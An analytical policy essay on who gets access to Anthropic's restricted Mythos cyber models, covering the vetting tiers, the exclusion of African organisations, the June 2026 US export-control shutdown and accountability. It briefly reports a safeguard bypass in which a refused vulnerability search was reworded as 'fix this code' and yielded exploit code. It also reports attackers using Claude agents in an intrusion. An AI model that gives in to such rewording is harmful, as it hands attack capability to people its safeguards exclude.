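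According to Anthropic, a successful attack on the code of any of the 150 or so members added in June could be catastrophic, in most cases for more than 100 million people. This criterion favours organisations with users in many countries. Kenya has fewer than 60 million people, so even an attack on a system that served every Kenyan would fall far short of that number. A router maker with customers on five continents therefore ranks above the Kenyan health ministry, even if an attack would harm each of the ministry's patients more. However, 100 million was not a strict minimum, since Anthropic wrote that "most" of the members met it.

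Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new members, so most of what the public knows about them comes from the press. The Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* lists 14 countries besides the United States and Britain, citing a person familiar with the matter: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. Other unnamed sources told the FT that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had access too. The newspaper also named Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom in South Korea, the payments network Swift, and Euroclear, which settles securities trades.

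A few organisations have publicly confirmed their own involvement. IBM announced in May that it had joined, and Britain's AI Security Institute published its tests of Mythos Preview in April. Being on the June list did not mean that the others already had the model. India's Business Today (2026) reported that new organisations first had to pass security checks.

The list contains no country in Africa, Latin America, the Gulf or South-East Asia, and India is the only country on it that is not rich. The list may be incomplete, because Anthropic spoke of more than 15 countries. If that number excludes both the United States and Britain, at least two are missing.

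The secrecy also makes the programme harder to study. Mosk counted Oracle and Cloudflare among the firms without access, but the Financial Times reported that Oracle, like Cloudflare, had the model before June.

### The tiers since October

In October Anthropic stopped choosing participants by invitation and began taking applications to the three tiers of its Cyber Verification Program. Each tier has different conditions.

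| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| What they must show | Identity and a description of their security work | An established testing team or firm | Authority to test critical systems, and work that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
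| Who decides | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

This is a large change for the lowest tier. A volunteer who maintains open-source software can apply with a passport, a phone and a paid Claude plan. Independent researchers, whom Anthropic had left out of Glasswing, can apply too.

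The top tier, Specialized Access, has the fewest restrictions and is much harder to enter. Operating a power grid is not enough to qualify, because Anthropic expects Defense Access to be enough for most infrastructure companies. A power company in Ghana that applies now would normally start with Defense Access, where the safeguards still block most difficult hacking tasks. But existing Glasswing members, including companies that Anthropic picked in April, moved into Specialized Access without a new review for the models they already used.

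Anthropic's rules contain no list of eligible countries, but an early October version did explain why Anthropic might refuse an organisation. According to that version, Anthropic considers the laws where the organisation operates, the risk that someone diverts the model to another use, and the risk that a government forces the organisation to give it access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, although they are not banned if the report about NATO is right. A later version of the page omits these reasons.

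An applicant that Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. The rules provide no appeal to anyone outside Anthropic. Reapplying can help a wrongly refused company if the problem was a missing document, but not if it was the legal system of the company's country.

OpenAI also vets its users, but the Financial Times reported in June that it had given GPT-5.5, which had similar abilities to Mythos Preview, to a larger group of trusted partners. Like OpenAI, Anthropic now lets security firms use its models for their customers, if it approves the service first. The firm's staff use Claude, and the customer receives a finished report or corrected code. Open-source projects do not need to apply for Google's fixes, but owners of private systems cannot get fixes this way.

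### What stands in an applicant's way

The hardest barrier to overcome is the applicant's location or ownership. Anthropic does not offer its services in China or Russia. In September 2025, seven months before Glasswing began, it also barred companies whose majority owners are in unsupported regions, wherever the companies operate. If a Chinese group bought most of a German engineering firm, the firm would lose access even if its staff, customers and computers all stayed in Germany. Mosk lists Huawei, Lenovo, Yandex and Kaspersky among the excluded companies. People in many other countries use these companies' products, so the ban also affects users whom Anthropic has no reason to exclude.

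Defense Access requires a second login factor and new access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December it also requires login methods that resist phishing, such as a physical security key. For Red Team Access, an organisation also needs background checks on its staff, devices it controls, and limits on its network's outgoing connections. A small testing firm without one of the better-known credentials must have been registered for a year and employ at least two certified testers.

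These rules are reasonable, since an attacker who broke into a careless member's systems could use that member's access to the model. But they also exclude organisations with weak security, which often have the most flaws to find.

Price is a smaller barrier to access than it was in April. Mythos 5.2 now costs $8 per million input tokens, so having it read a million-line program once, at roughly ten tokens a line, costs about $80, compared with $250 at the April price. A serious search of the program requires many passes and a lot of output, so the bill could reach thousands of dollars. That is easy for a national bank to pay but perhaps too much for a district hospital. Anthropic gave the first Glasswing members free credits.

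A bank in Lagos that uses Claude sends its code over the internet to a data centre elsewhere, so a local shortage of computing capacity is less of a barrier than it may seem. Gorsky points out that Africa has 18% of the world's population but less than 1% of its data-centre capacity, and that almost 600 million Africans have no electricity. The shortage of computing capacity matters more to an organisation that Anthropic has refused and that wants to run an open-weight model on its own machines.

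Some organisations are not allowed to send their code or data abroad. Indian banks and government bodies often need a service that processes requests inside the country. Business Standard's *Anthropic brings in-country Claude inference to India via Amazon Bedrock* reports that Anthropic now offers this for Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. The tiers of the Cyber Verification Program start with newer models, so an Indian bank that must keep its data in the country can use a good general model but not Mythos.

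Finally, someone has to read the findings and fix the code. Gorsky estimates that Africa has fewer than 300,000 cybersecurity professionals, and only about 11% of the continent's graduates have had formal digital training. A ministry without such staff could hire an approved security firm, if one operates in that country and the ministry can pay for it.

### Admissions since October

The clearest foreign case is Daiichi Life, a Japanese insurer. CNA's *Japan's Daiichi Life to deploy Anthropic's Mythos for cyber defence, Nikkei reports* says the company will start using Mythos as early as February 2027, mainly on systems that hold the addresses and medical records of about 36.5 million customers in Japan. According to the Nikkei newspaper, it would be the first Japanese insurer publicly known to have approval. Daiichi Life serves far fewer than 100 million people, which suggests that Anthropic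 now admits organisations of mainly national importance.

But Japan was already on the June list and has close ties to the United States. An approval for a bank in Brazil or a ministry in Senegal would be better evidence that the programme had opened up. Reports of approvals may also make the programme look more open than it is, because companies that Anthropic refuses have little reason to tell the press.

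On 30 November, Anthropic announced in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) that vetted security teams at public bodies in the United States could use Mythos 5.2 through a separate route, AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud service for American government work.

### The case for a small group

Anthropic's main argument is the risk of misuse, since every additional member is another way for an attacker to reach the model.

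This risk grows with the number of members. If each of *n* members has an independent chance *p* of letting an attacker use its access in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were one in a thousand, a number chosen only for illustration, the chance would be about 5% with 50 members, 18% with 200, and almost 100% with 10,000.

Each new member may add less benefit than the last. If Anthropic first admits the organisations with the most users, each later one protects fewer people but adds about as much risk. At some point the added risk exceeds the added protection, and Anthropic should stop admitting members. This is a reasonable way to allocate a dangerous tool if the estimates of protection and risk are roughly right.

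Anthropic's figures support the choice of large software companies. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source code found 5,500 between April and October. The company expects the true effect to be at least five times higher, because the data come from a survey of a limited number of partners. That extrapolation is doubtful, since the partners that supplied data may have used the model more than the others. Even the 129,000 would have been hard to reach if the partners had no engineers to check the findings.

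Some evidence also supports the fear of misuse. Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 on 12 June, days after it began offering the model to approved users. US officials were reportedly worried that a group linked to China had gained access to it, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026). The article does not confirm that this happened. If the group did gain access, vetting failed to stop the kind of user it was meant to exclude, although a public release would have let in many more.

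The harm from such a failure depends on what the intruder gets. Members use Mythos as a service and never receive its parameters, so Anthropic can close a stolen account. A thief who copied the parameters could use the model indefinitely, but that theft would most likely start at Anthropic or the cloud companies that run the model, so the number of members hardly affects the risk.

Anthropic also gave a reason that has less to do with misuse, arguing in its launch announcement that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. A government outside that group may accept the argument about criminals and still object to this one, because it makes excluding that government's country part of the purpose.

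Limiting access to a small group is hardest to justify as a long-term plan, because Anthropic itself expects hundreds of thousands of defenders to need such tools. With that many users, some misuse is almost certain, so wider access has to rely on monitoring and on finished products such as Claude Security.

### The case against, and the paper on Africa

Gorsky, who teaches at the Holon Institute of Technology in Israel, made the opposing case at a conference in Addis Ababa in June 2026. He argues that two "locks" keep African countries from the best defensive models.

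The "gating" lock is the developer's power to choose its users. The developer is a private American company, and no policy adopted in Kenya or South Africa can change its choice. The "vendor" lock is Africa's dependence on Chinese network equipment, whose makers Anthropic excludes. Gorsky doesn't think African governments were foolish to buy it. Chinese companies offered competitive equipment, quick construction and loans that Western competitors would not match, and nobody could have known in the 2010s that a supplier's nationality would determine whether it could use an AI model. African governments can still change suppliers, but replacing a national phone network takes years.

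He worries most about the timing. African organisations cannot use the restricted model while the ability is rare, and once an equivalent model spreads, attackers can use it without anyone's approval. The release of GLM-5.3 in August confirmed his concern about how quickly this would happen. African defenders can download GLM-5.3 too, but the shortage of engineers and computing power then becomes a bigger obstacle than Anthropic's refusal.

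Some of the harm Gorsky describes would continue even if Anthropic admitted every African bank. He cites fraud against mobile-money services, which handle about $1.4 trillion a year, and a rise of more than 260% in deepfake incidents in South Africa. Although Mythos can find a missing check in the code of a payment program, it cannot by itself stop a criminal from opening an account using a deepfaked face.

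A break-in at a North African government's technology authority is closer to what Glasswing is for. The Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026) discusses Anthropic's September report on the misuse of Claude, which covers the case. Attackers used Claude agents to gather information and build the infrastructure for the intrusion. They exposed more than 300,000 identity records and data on over 500,000 companies, according to iAfrica's *ISS*. Anthropic's safeguards did not stop them from using Claude this way. Mythos might have helped the authority if the attackers got in through a flaw in its own code, but not if they used a password that an employee had given away.

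Mosk's criticism is about fairness between companies. He compares Anthropic's restriction to an export control imposed by a private company, because it distributes an important technology along geopolitical lines. The excluded companies had to search their products with weaker tools.

Americans have complained about the selection too. After the June suspension, the US government let more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again before anyone else. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, objected that "no one knows how these companies are picked", according to Nairametrics' *US lifts Anthropic ban, allows Mythos 5 access* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he disliked the idea of the government choosing the customers.

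### Was no African organisation inside?

Gorsky writes that "No African entity is inside" the Mythos programme. That was probably true of the organisations whose names were public in June. The Financial Times named no African country or organisation either.

The full claim is harder to establish, because Anthropic kept most of its members' names secret. Gorsky reasons from nine American companies, NATO and ENISA, out of a group of about 200. An African telephone company or bank could have been among the rest, though the country list makes this unlikely.

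Gorsky's claim also needs updating, because he wrote before the October tiers, when organisations had to wait for Anthropic to choose them. An African organisation, such as a Kenyan bank, can now apply for Defense Access if Anthropic offers its services in that country and the organisation meets the security requirements. If accepted, it can use Mythos models with some of the blocks removed. Gorsky's description of the gating lock still holds, since Anthropic decides who gets access and can withdraw it later.

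### How far fixes by global vendors answer the objection

A defender of Glasswing could argue that a Kenyan bank can benefit without being a member, because it gets the same fixes for Windows and Chrome as a bank in New York. Anthropic's criterion of 100 million people favours the makers of such products.

The reply fails for the bank's own mobile app and the settings of its servers, which no American vendor will fix.

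Giving local organisations access could more than double the 10% protection that the programme gave Country B in the earlier example. Suppose these organisations search their own systems, which contain another 30% of the country's flaws, and develop fixes for half of those flaws. Because they run the systems themselves, they install 90% of the fixes. That adds 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 13.5 percentage points, and raises total protection to 23.5%.

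Local access more than doubles Country B's protection in this example, mainly because the organisation that finds the flaw can also install the fix. The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the local organisations having engineers who can fix half of the flaws. If they fixed half as many, the gain would fall to less than seven points.

Anthropic's way of counting can also favour smaller countries if Anthropic applies it to security firms as well as software makers. One approved firm in Nairobi could check the systems of dozens of hospitals and banks that would not individually qualify for Red Team Access. The firm would need Anthropic's approval to offer this service as well as for its own access.

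## Can the developer's own government stop or steer a programme?

An organisation that Anthropic has approved can still lose access to Mythos if the US government objects. On 12 June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer worldwide. In April, officials had tried to influence the membership of Project Glasswing without issuing an order.

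### The White House objects to new members

In late April, about 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic proposed to admit roughly 70 more. White House officials told the company they opposed the plan, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. Lowenkron and Anderson (2026) reported the same in *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access*, citing an administration official.

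The officials were worried about security, with some reason, because a small group from a private online forum had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Some officials also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many new members without slowing down the government's own work with the model. This second worry is unrelated to misuse. A bank in Tokyo would draw on the same limited computing power as an agency in Washington, and the White House has an obvious interest in the agency's work.

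No law required Anthropic to ask permission, but its relations with the government were already bad. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, after the company refused to allow their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label Anthropic was fighting in court. Even so, on 2 June it announced about 150 new members, more than twice as many as it had proposed in April. It is unclear whether officials had dropped their objection or Anthropic went ahead without their agreement.

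On the same day, Trump signed an executive order on new AI models. Developers may give the government up to 30 days to examine certain advanced models before release, mainly to assess their hacking ability. The order expressly does not require developers to obtain a licence. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, which the president dropped after AI companies complained that it would slow them down, according to the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank.

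### From the letter of 12 June to the return of Fable

Anthropic released the public Fable 5 and the less guarded Mythos 5 on 9 June. The US government, Britain's AISI and outside firms helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to get Fable to identify vulnerabilities that it should have declined to look for. Senior officials learned of the finding within days. The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. A senior White House official told Politico that the government had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate, according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic says officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details, according to an article by Elly Rostoum for CEPA, a think tank on US-European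 relations.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model. This included an engineer in Paris, a French engineer in San Francisco, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern.

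Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its other models kept working.

Two weeks later, in a letter of 26 June, Commerce allowed Anthropic to resume supplying Mythos 5 to certain "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). These were more than 100 American companies and agencies, and their foreign employees could use the model too, according to Park (2026), in *Trump Admin Clears Anthropic’s Mythos AI for 100+ US Orgs*. Foreign organisations, such as French banks, therefore remained without access.

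On 30 June Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on the release of future models, and tell the government about malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to TechCentral's *Washington backs down on Anthropic AI export curbs* (2026).

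In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it will give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, assign staff and computing power to joint research, and share its threat reports with officials before publishing them. The company also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but stops more harmless programming requests than before. Fable therefore became slightly less useful to programmers in every country after Anthropic's negotiation with the government.

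### Who kept Mythos and who waited

Commerce's letter named Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but not the older Mythos Preview. Press reports often call both restricted models "Mythos", which makes it hard to tell what each organisation lost.

| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | A few Glasswing partners | Glasswing members |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers | At least some early partners |
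| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Over 100 American organisations | At least some early partners |
| From 1 July | The public | The same American organisations, with most other members waiting | At least some early partners in June; later position unclear |
| By 10 September | The public | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as well | Unclear |

Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that two companies, Cisco and the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos, confirmed they had kept access to Mythos Preview. Both are American, so their cases do not show whether members abroad kept access too. Constantin describes ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as cut off.

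ENISA probably lost an offer of access rather than existing access. The Financial Times had counted the agency among the organisations with access in early June, but Bloomberg's later *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that Anthropic first proposed access in late May and that the two sides then negotiated for months over its type and scope.

The European Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. That was three months after the first partners got the model, and about two weeks after Z.ai had published the parameters of GLM-5.3 for anyone to download. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. According to Bloomberg's source, AISI did not get it either, although AISI had been among the first organisations outside the United States to test the original Mythos. Bloomberg does not say whether Anthropic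 or the US government made that decision.

Australia also had to wait. Its security agencies had received a preview version of Mythos about two weeks before the order. Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI* reported in early July that the agencies had Fable again but not Mythos. It is unclear whether they had lost the preview or were waiting for Mythos 5.

The delay continued after 30 June, although Commerce no longer required a licence for anyone. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government before expanding access to other Glasswing partners at home and abroad. The foreign members were waiting for an approval that, as far as the public record shows, was not legally required.

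The order did not affect fixes that Glasswing had already produced, so organisations abroad that needed the model to search their own code had the most to lose.

### Was the alarm justified?

The government's worry was reasonable in principle. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one model, so a method that bypassed all of Fable's safeguards would have given the public an ability Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He also said Anthropic refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model.

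If he was right, the shutdown also protected people abroad. A hospital in Manila does not care which government stopped the attack.

Evidence that has come out since suggests otherwise. The Amazon researchers had taken open-source code with known vulnerabilities, added code with planted flaws, and asked several models to review it. Fable refused, but when they asked the models to "fix this code", it did. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could use a flaw. Anthropic found that all eight other models it tested could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese one.

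Anthropic had a strong interest in making the finding look harmless, but others agreed with it. Anthropic showed the research to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity. Nearly 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls, arguing that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely good. *The Anthropic episode*, by Christakis, cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading.

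Officials had to decide quickly, before anyone had run the comparison with other models. The time pressure excuses some of the error but makes the process look worse, because a few days of testing would probably have shown how little the technique added.

Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases under a law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for this in an essay days before the letter arrived. But the company objected that a narrow bypass of this kind should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new models, because no developer can yet prevent every bypass.

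### Is using a model an export?

The US Commerce Department controls exports through the Export Administration Regulations. Officials usually have to publish a new rule, and often invite comments, before it binds anyone. Commerce can avoid this process by sending a single company an "is-informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter takes effect immediately. Commerce has used such letters for years to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China.

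The June letter was much broader. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the requirement to foreigners of every nationality. Commerce also cited a law that permits interim controls on emerging technology. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth unprecedented, though the use of a private letter was familiar.

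The legal difficulty is whether anything leaves the developer's country when Claude answers a question from someone in Lyon. There are three ways to argue that it does.

The simplest case concerns the model's parameters, or weights. A file of weights is a piece of technology, so sending it abroad would plausibly be an export. American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). But Anthropic's customers never receive its weights, so a control on the weights would affect the company's foreign employees and hardly anyone else.

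A second argument is that the regulations might cover the model's answers. They define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, argues that instructions for building such a tool might therefore count as technology. A ban on all foreign use would then be hard to defend if Anthropic's filters work, because few such answers would get out. If the filters don't work, Commerce can argue that it has to stop foreign users from asking. Harvard Law Review finds this argument less convincing, because Commerce restricted the two models without identifying any particular answers or controlled items.

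The broadest claim, that access itself is an export, conflicts most with the historical record. The Commerce Department had long advised that renting out computing power is a service, since the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It had also said that technology is not released merely because someone could access it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered such access.

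Commerce's best reply is distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering. With enough work, a skilled programmer can turn a finished program back into something like its source code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make a program an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with Fable one.

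Rozenshtein calls the government's legal framework at least plausible on its face, while Harvard Law Review considers it novel and uncertain. They differ partly in emphasis, since neither thinks the law plainly covers every foreigner's use of a model. Rozenshtein worries more that the government used the power without published standards or a defined procedure, and he wants Congress to supply them.

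A court might have settled some of this. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June after its Canadian teams lost access. Anthropic chose to negotiate, and Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later. Negotiation probably restored access faster than a lawsuit would have, but it left unresolved whether the government has the power it claims. The next company to receive such a letter will face the same choice between obeying within hours and arguing for months.

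### A weapon against Europe?

European politicians read the order as proof that the United States could switch off their technology. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said a nation dependent on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". The British MP Al Carns said British researchers, companies and hospitals had been using or testing the model and now could not.

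Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, thinks they misread the government's purpose. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable for everyone, including Americans. When Anthropic did not, officials used the strongest legal tool available, export law, which happens to distinguish between Americans and foreigners. Americans and Europeans lost access to Fable for the same length of time. Christakis found no other law that clearly let officials act so fast. Emergency economic powers require a threat from abroad, the Defense Production Act is mainly about ordering goods, and no agency can recall an AI model as it might recall a drug.

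He also points out that Europe has argued for years that governments should act when a powerful model's safeguards fail. A European regulator with the same warning would have been under pressure to act similarly. But he does not defend the secrecy or the failure to warn allies.

This argument is persuasive about Fable and about motive. It is weaker for Mythos 5, because from 26 June the government did sort users by where their employer was based. American organisations, including their foreign staff, got the model back first, while ENISA waited until September. Officials could vet American companies more easily and cared more about protecting them. That can explain this order without any hostility to Europe, though the reason makes little difference to a power company in Spain.

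The next order might not affect every user. Anthropic shut down the models worldwide only because it could not tell which users were foreign. It has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect customers' citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. If it can identify foreign users next time, Americans could keep access while everyone else loses it. Far fewer US voters and companies would then complain, and such complaints probably helped to end the first shutdown.

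Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. The order covered a Canadian defending a hospital but not an American criminal. A former US official told the New York Times it was absurd to allow sales of advanced AI chips to China while denying Canadians access to a model inside the United States.

Rostoum concludes that allied governments that build their operations on American models are at Washington's mercy. The R Street Institute, which usually argues for less regulation, adds that any future administration can now use the same tool against any developer. The power does exist, and Lutnick explicitly kept it, but both may overstate how freely a government can use it. According to Rozenshtein, officials also wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. The complete shutdown of Fable lasted less than three weeks.

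A bank that scans its code once a quarter can bear a three-week interruption. The interruption is much worse for a bank that relies on the model to investigate break-ins, since an attack may come during it. Either bank can expect another interruption to begin without notice.

### Government influence after June

OpenAI had a similar experience without any published order. In June the White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed but said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to Gold (2026) in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by 18 July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers.

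The June executive order formally leaves developers free to refuse a review. HSF Kramer doubts that they are free in practice, now that they have all seen that Commerce can restrict a model by letter. Anthropic's cooperation with the government's testers before it launched Fable did not stop Commerce from restricting the model three days after the launch, although refusing would probably not have been safer.

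The government takes part in reviewing applicants for Specialized Access, Anthropic's least restricted tier. This could help a foreign organisation, because a government that has already agreed to its membership has less reason to cut it off later. It could also let officials keep out an organisation for reasons of trade or diplomacy. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether this had happened, because neither Anthropic nor the government has to explain a refusal.

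Foreign access continued, at least for close allies. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by December, and Japan's Daiichi Life is due to start using Mythos in 2027.

In November Commerce returned to remote use with a rule targeting Chinese companies that rent the power of advanced American chips in other countries' data centres (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule does not cover the use of models such as Claude, but it departs from Commerce's old advice that providing computing power is not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had supported the bill on remote access, apparently believing that it needed a new law. Now that Commerce claims control over the remote use of chips, it may find it easier to claim the same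 for models.

The rule also formally removed a Biden-era control on exporting model weights that nobody had enforced. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule added a licence requirement, with exceptions, for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Organisations that want to avoid American developers by running an open-weight model in their own country may still need American chips, and so may need the same department's permission.

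According to these law firms' descriptions, neither the executive order nor the November rule promises allied governments continued access to a model or warning before they lose it. An ally has to ask the White House or the developer whether it will keep its access, and the answer can change.

### China's power over its own developers

China's government has similar power over companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. Since 2023 it has required a security assessment for generative AI services that could influence public opinion, which in practice covers most public chatbots. It can also restrict technology exports, and in 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to its list of controlled technologies, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. Since 2021, makers of network products have had to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days, so officials can learn of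 a flaw before users abroad have a patch.

A foreign company that uses a Chinese model through the developer's own service is therefore about as exposed to the Chinese government as a foreign customer of Anthropic is to the US government. Beijing has less control over open-weight models once people have downloaded them. It could forbid Z.ai to publish its next model, but existing copies of GLM-5.3 would keep working, although they will be out of date within months.

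## To whom does a developer answer in the countries it affects?

In June, a single letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, called this the first government recall of a deployed frontier cyber model. Neither Kenya nor Australia could have sent such a letter. People there need another way to make a developer explain itself if its programme fails them.

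Holding a company to account takes four things. The company must owe somebody a duty. Outsiders need enough information to judge whether it has met that duty. A forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament, must be able to demand answers, and the company must face consequences if its answers are poor. All four are in place for an English water company, because the law obliges it to supply safe water, it publishes test results, inspectors can question it and courts can fine it.

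### What Anthropic owes, and to whom

Anthropic describes its duty broadly. In the foreword to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei, one of the company's founders, cites a charter to develop AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity" and says the company owes the public an honest account of its work. On paper, the duty covers people in every country, including a patient in Manila.

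Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, which requires its directors to balance profit against a stated public purpose. The directors owe no duty to any particular person because of that purpose, and only shareholders can sue over it, generally with a combined stake of at least 2%. A patient in another country therefore cannot enforce it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and chooses some of its directors, adds its own comments to the annual report. The trust could in principle take up the patient's interests, but neither she nor her government has a right to be heard by it.

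Anthropic's contracts create firmer duties, but only to the other party. A partner can complain if Anthropic breaks their agreement. A hospital that runs the partner's software is not part of that agreement.

Among foreign authorities, financial regulators have come closest to hearing regularly about Glasswing's findings. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reported that Anthropic was preparing to brief the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from the larger economies, at the request of the Bank of England's governor. Australian, European and several Asian regulators were also following the findings. None of these bodies supervises Anthropic, so it could have declined the request. But the regulators supervise banks and can ask a bank in the programme what the model found in its systems.

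### What Anthropic publishes about Glasswing

Anthropic has never named most of Glasswing's members. It has published one broad criterion for admission, how much damage an attack on a member's code could do, but it has not published how it ranked candidates or whom it turned down.

Anthropic publishes much more about flaws in open-source code that it has found itself. It reveals each finding in stages in a public ledger. Before Anthropic contacts the maintainer, an entry shows only a date and a hash that fixes the details in advance. Once Anthropic has sent its report, the entry also shows the flaw's status and severity. The project's name and the type of flaw appear when the disclosure period ends. Anthropic never removes a hash, so it cannot quietly drop an embarrassing entry, but outsiders cannot tell whether it left any findings out of the ledger.

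The ledger has let outsiders find problems. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck in September, Garrity (2026) compared its entries with the totals on Anthropic's dashboard. The ledger listed fewer than half as many fixed findings as the dashboard, and the mismatch remained in November. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, but the maintainers agreed on that level for only 51.3%. Anthropic had also not updated the ledger from late May until shortly before Garrity wrote.

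By November the ledger had 7,349 entries, of which 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Together these made up 28% of the entries. Garrity asked how this fits with Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the reviewed findings were real. Part of the explanation is that Anthropic counts duplicates as real. The 94.2% therefore measures how often the model was right about a bug, and gives little indication of how often the bug was new to the maintainer.

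No such ledger exists for the partners' own software, which accounts for about 96% of the verified flaws that Anthropic claims. Some secrecy is necessary, because criminals could exploit a list of unpatched flaws in bank software. But Anthropic could let an independent auditor see the partners' records in confidence and publish only whether the totals are accurate.

Anthropic publishes some facts that embarrass it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a risk report in which Anthropic corrected an earlier rating of the danger from its models in February, from "very low" to "low". The report also discloses that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models for work outside their assignments. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this in April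 from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. The public learned of it from Anthropic's own account, so readers have to trust that the account is complete.

### The 90-day promise

At the launch on 7 April, Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days (by 6 July) on what it had learned and on the fixed vulnerabilities and other improvements it could disclose. It published an update on 22 May, 45 days early, so it kept the promise as worded.

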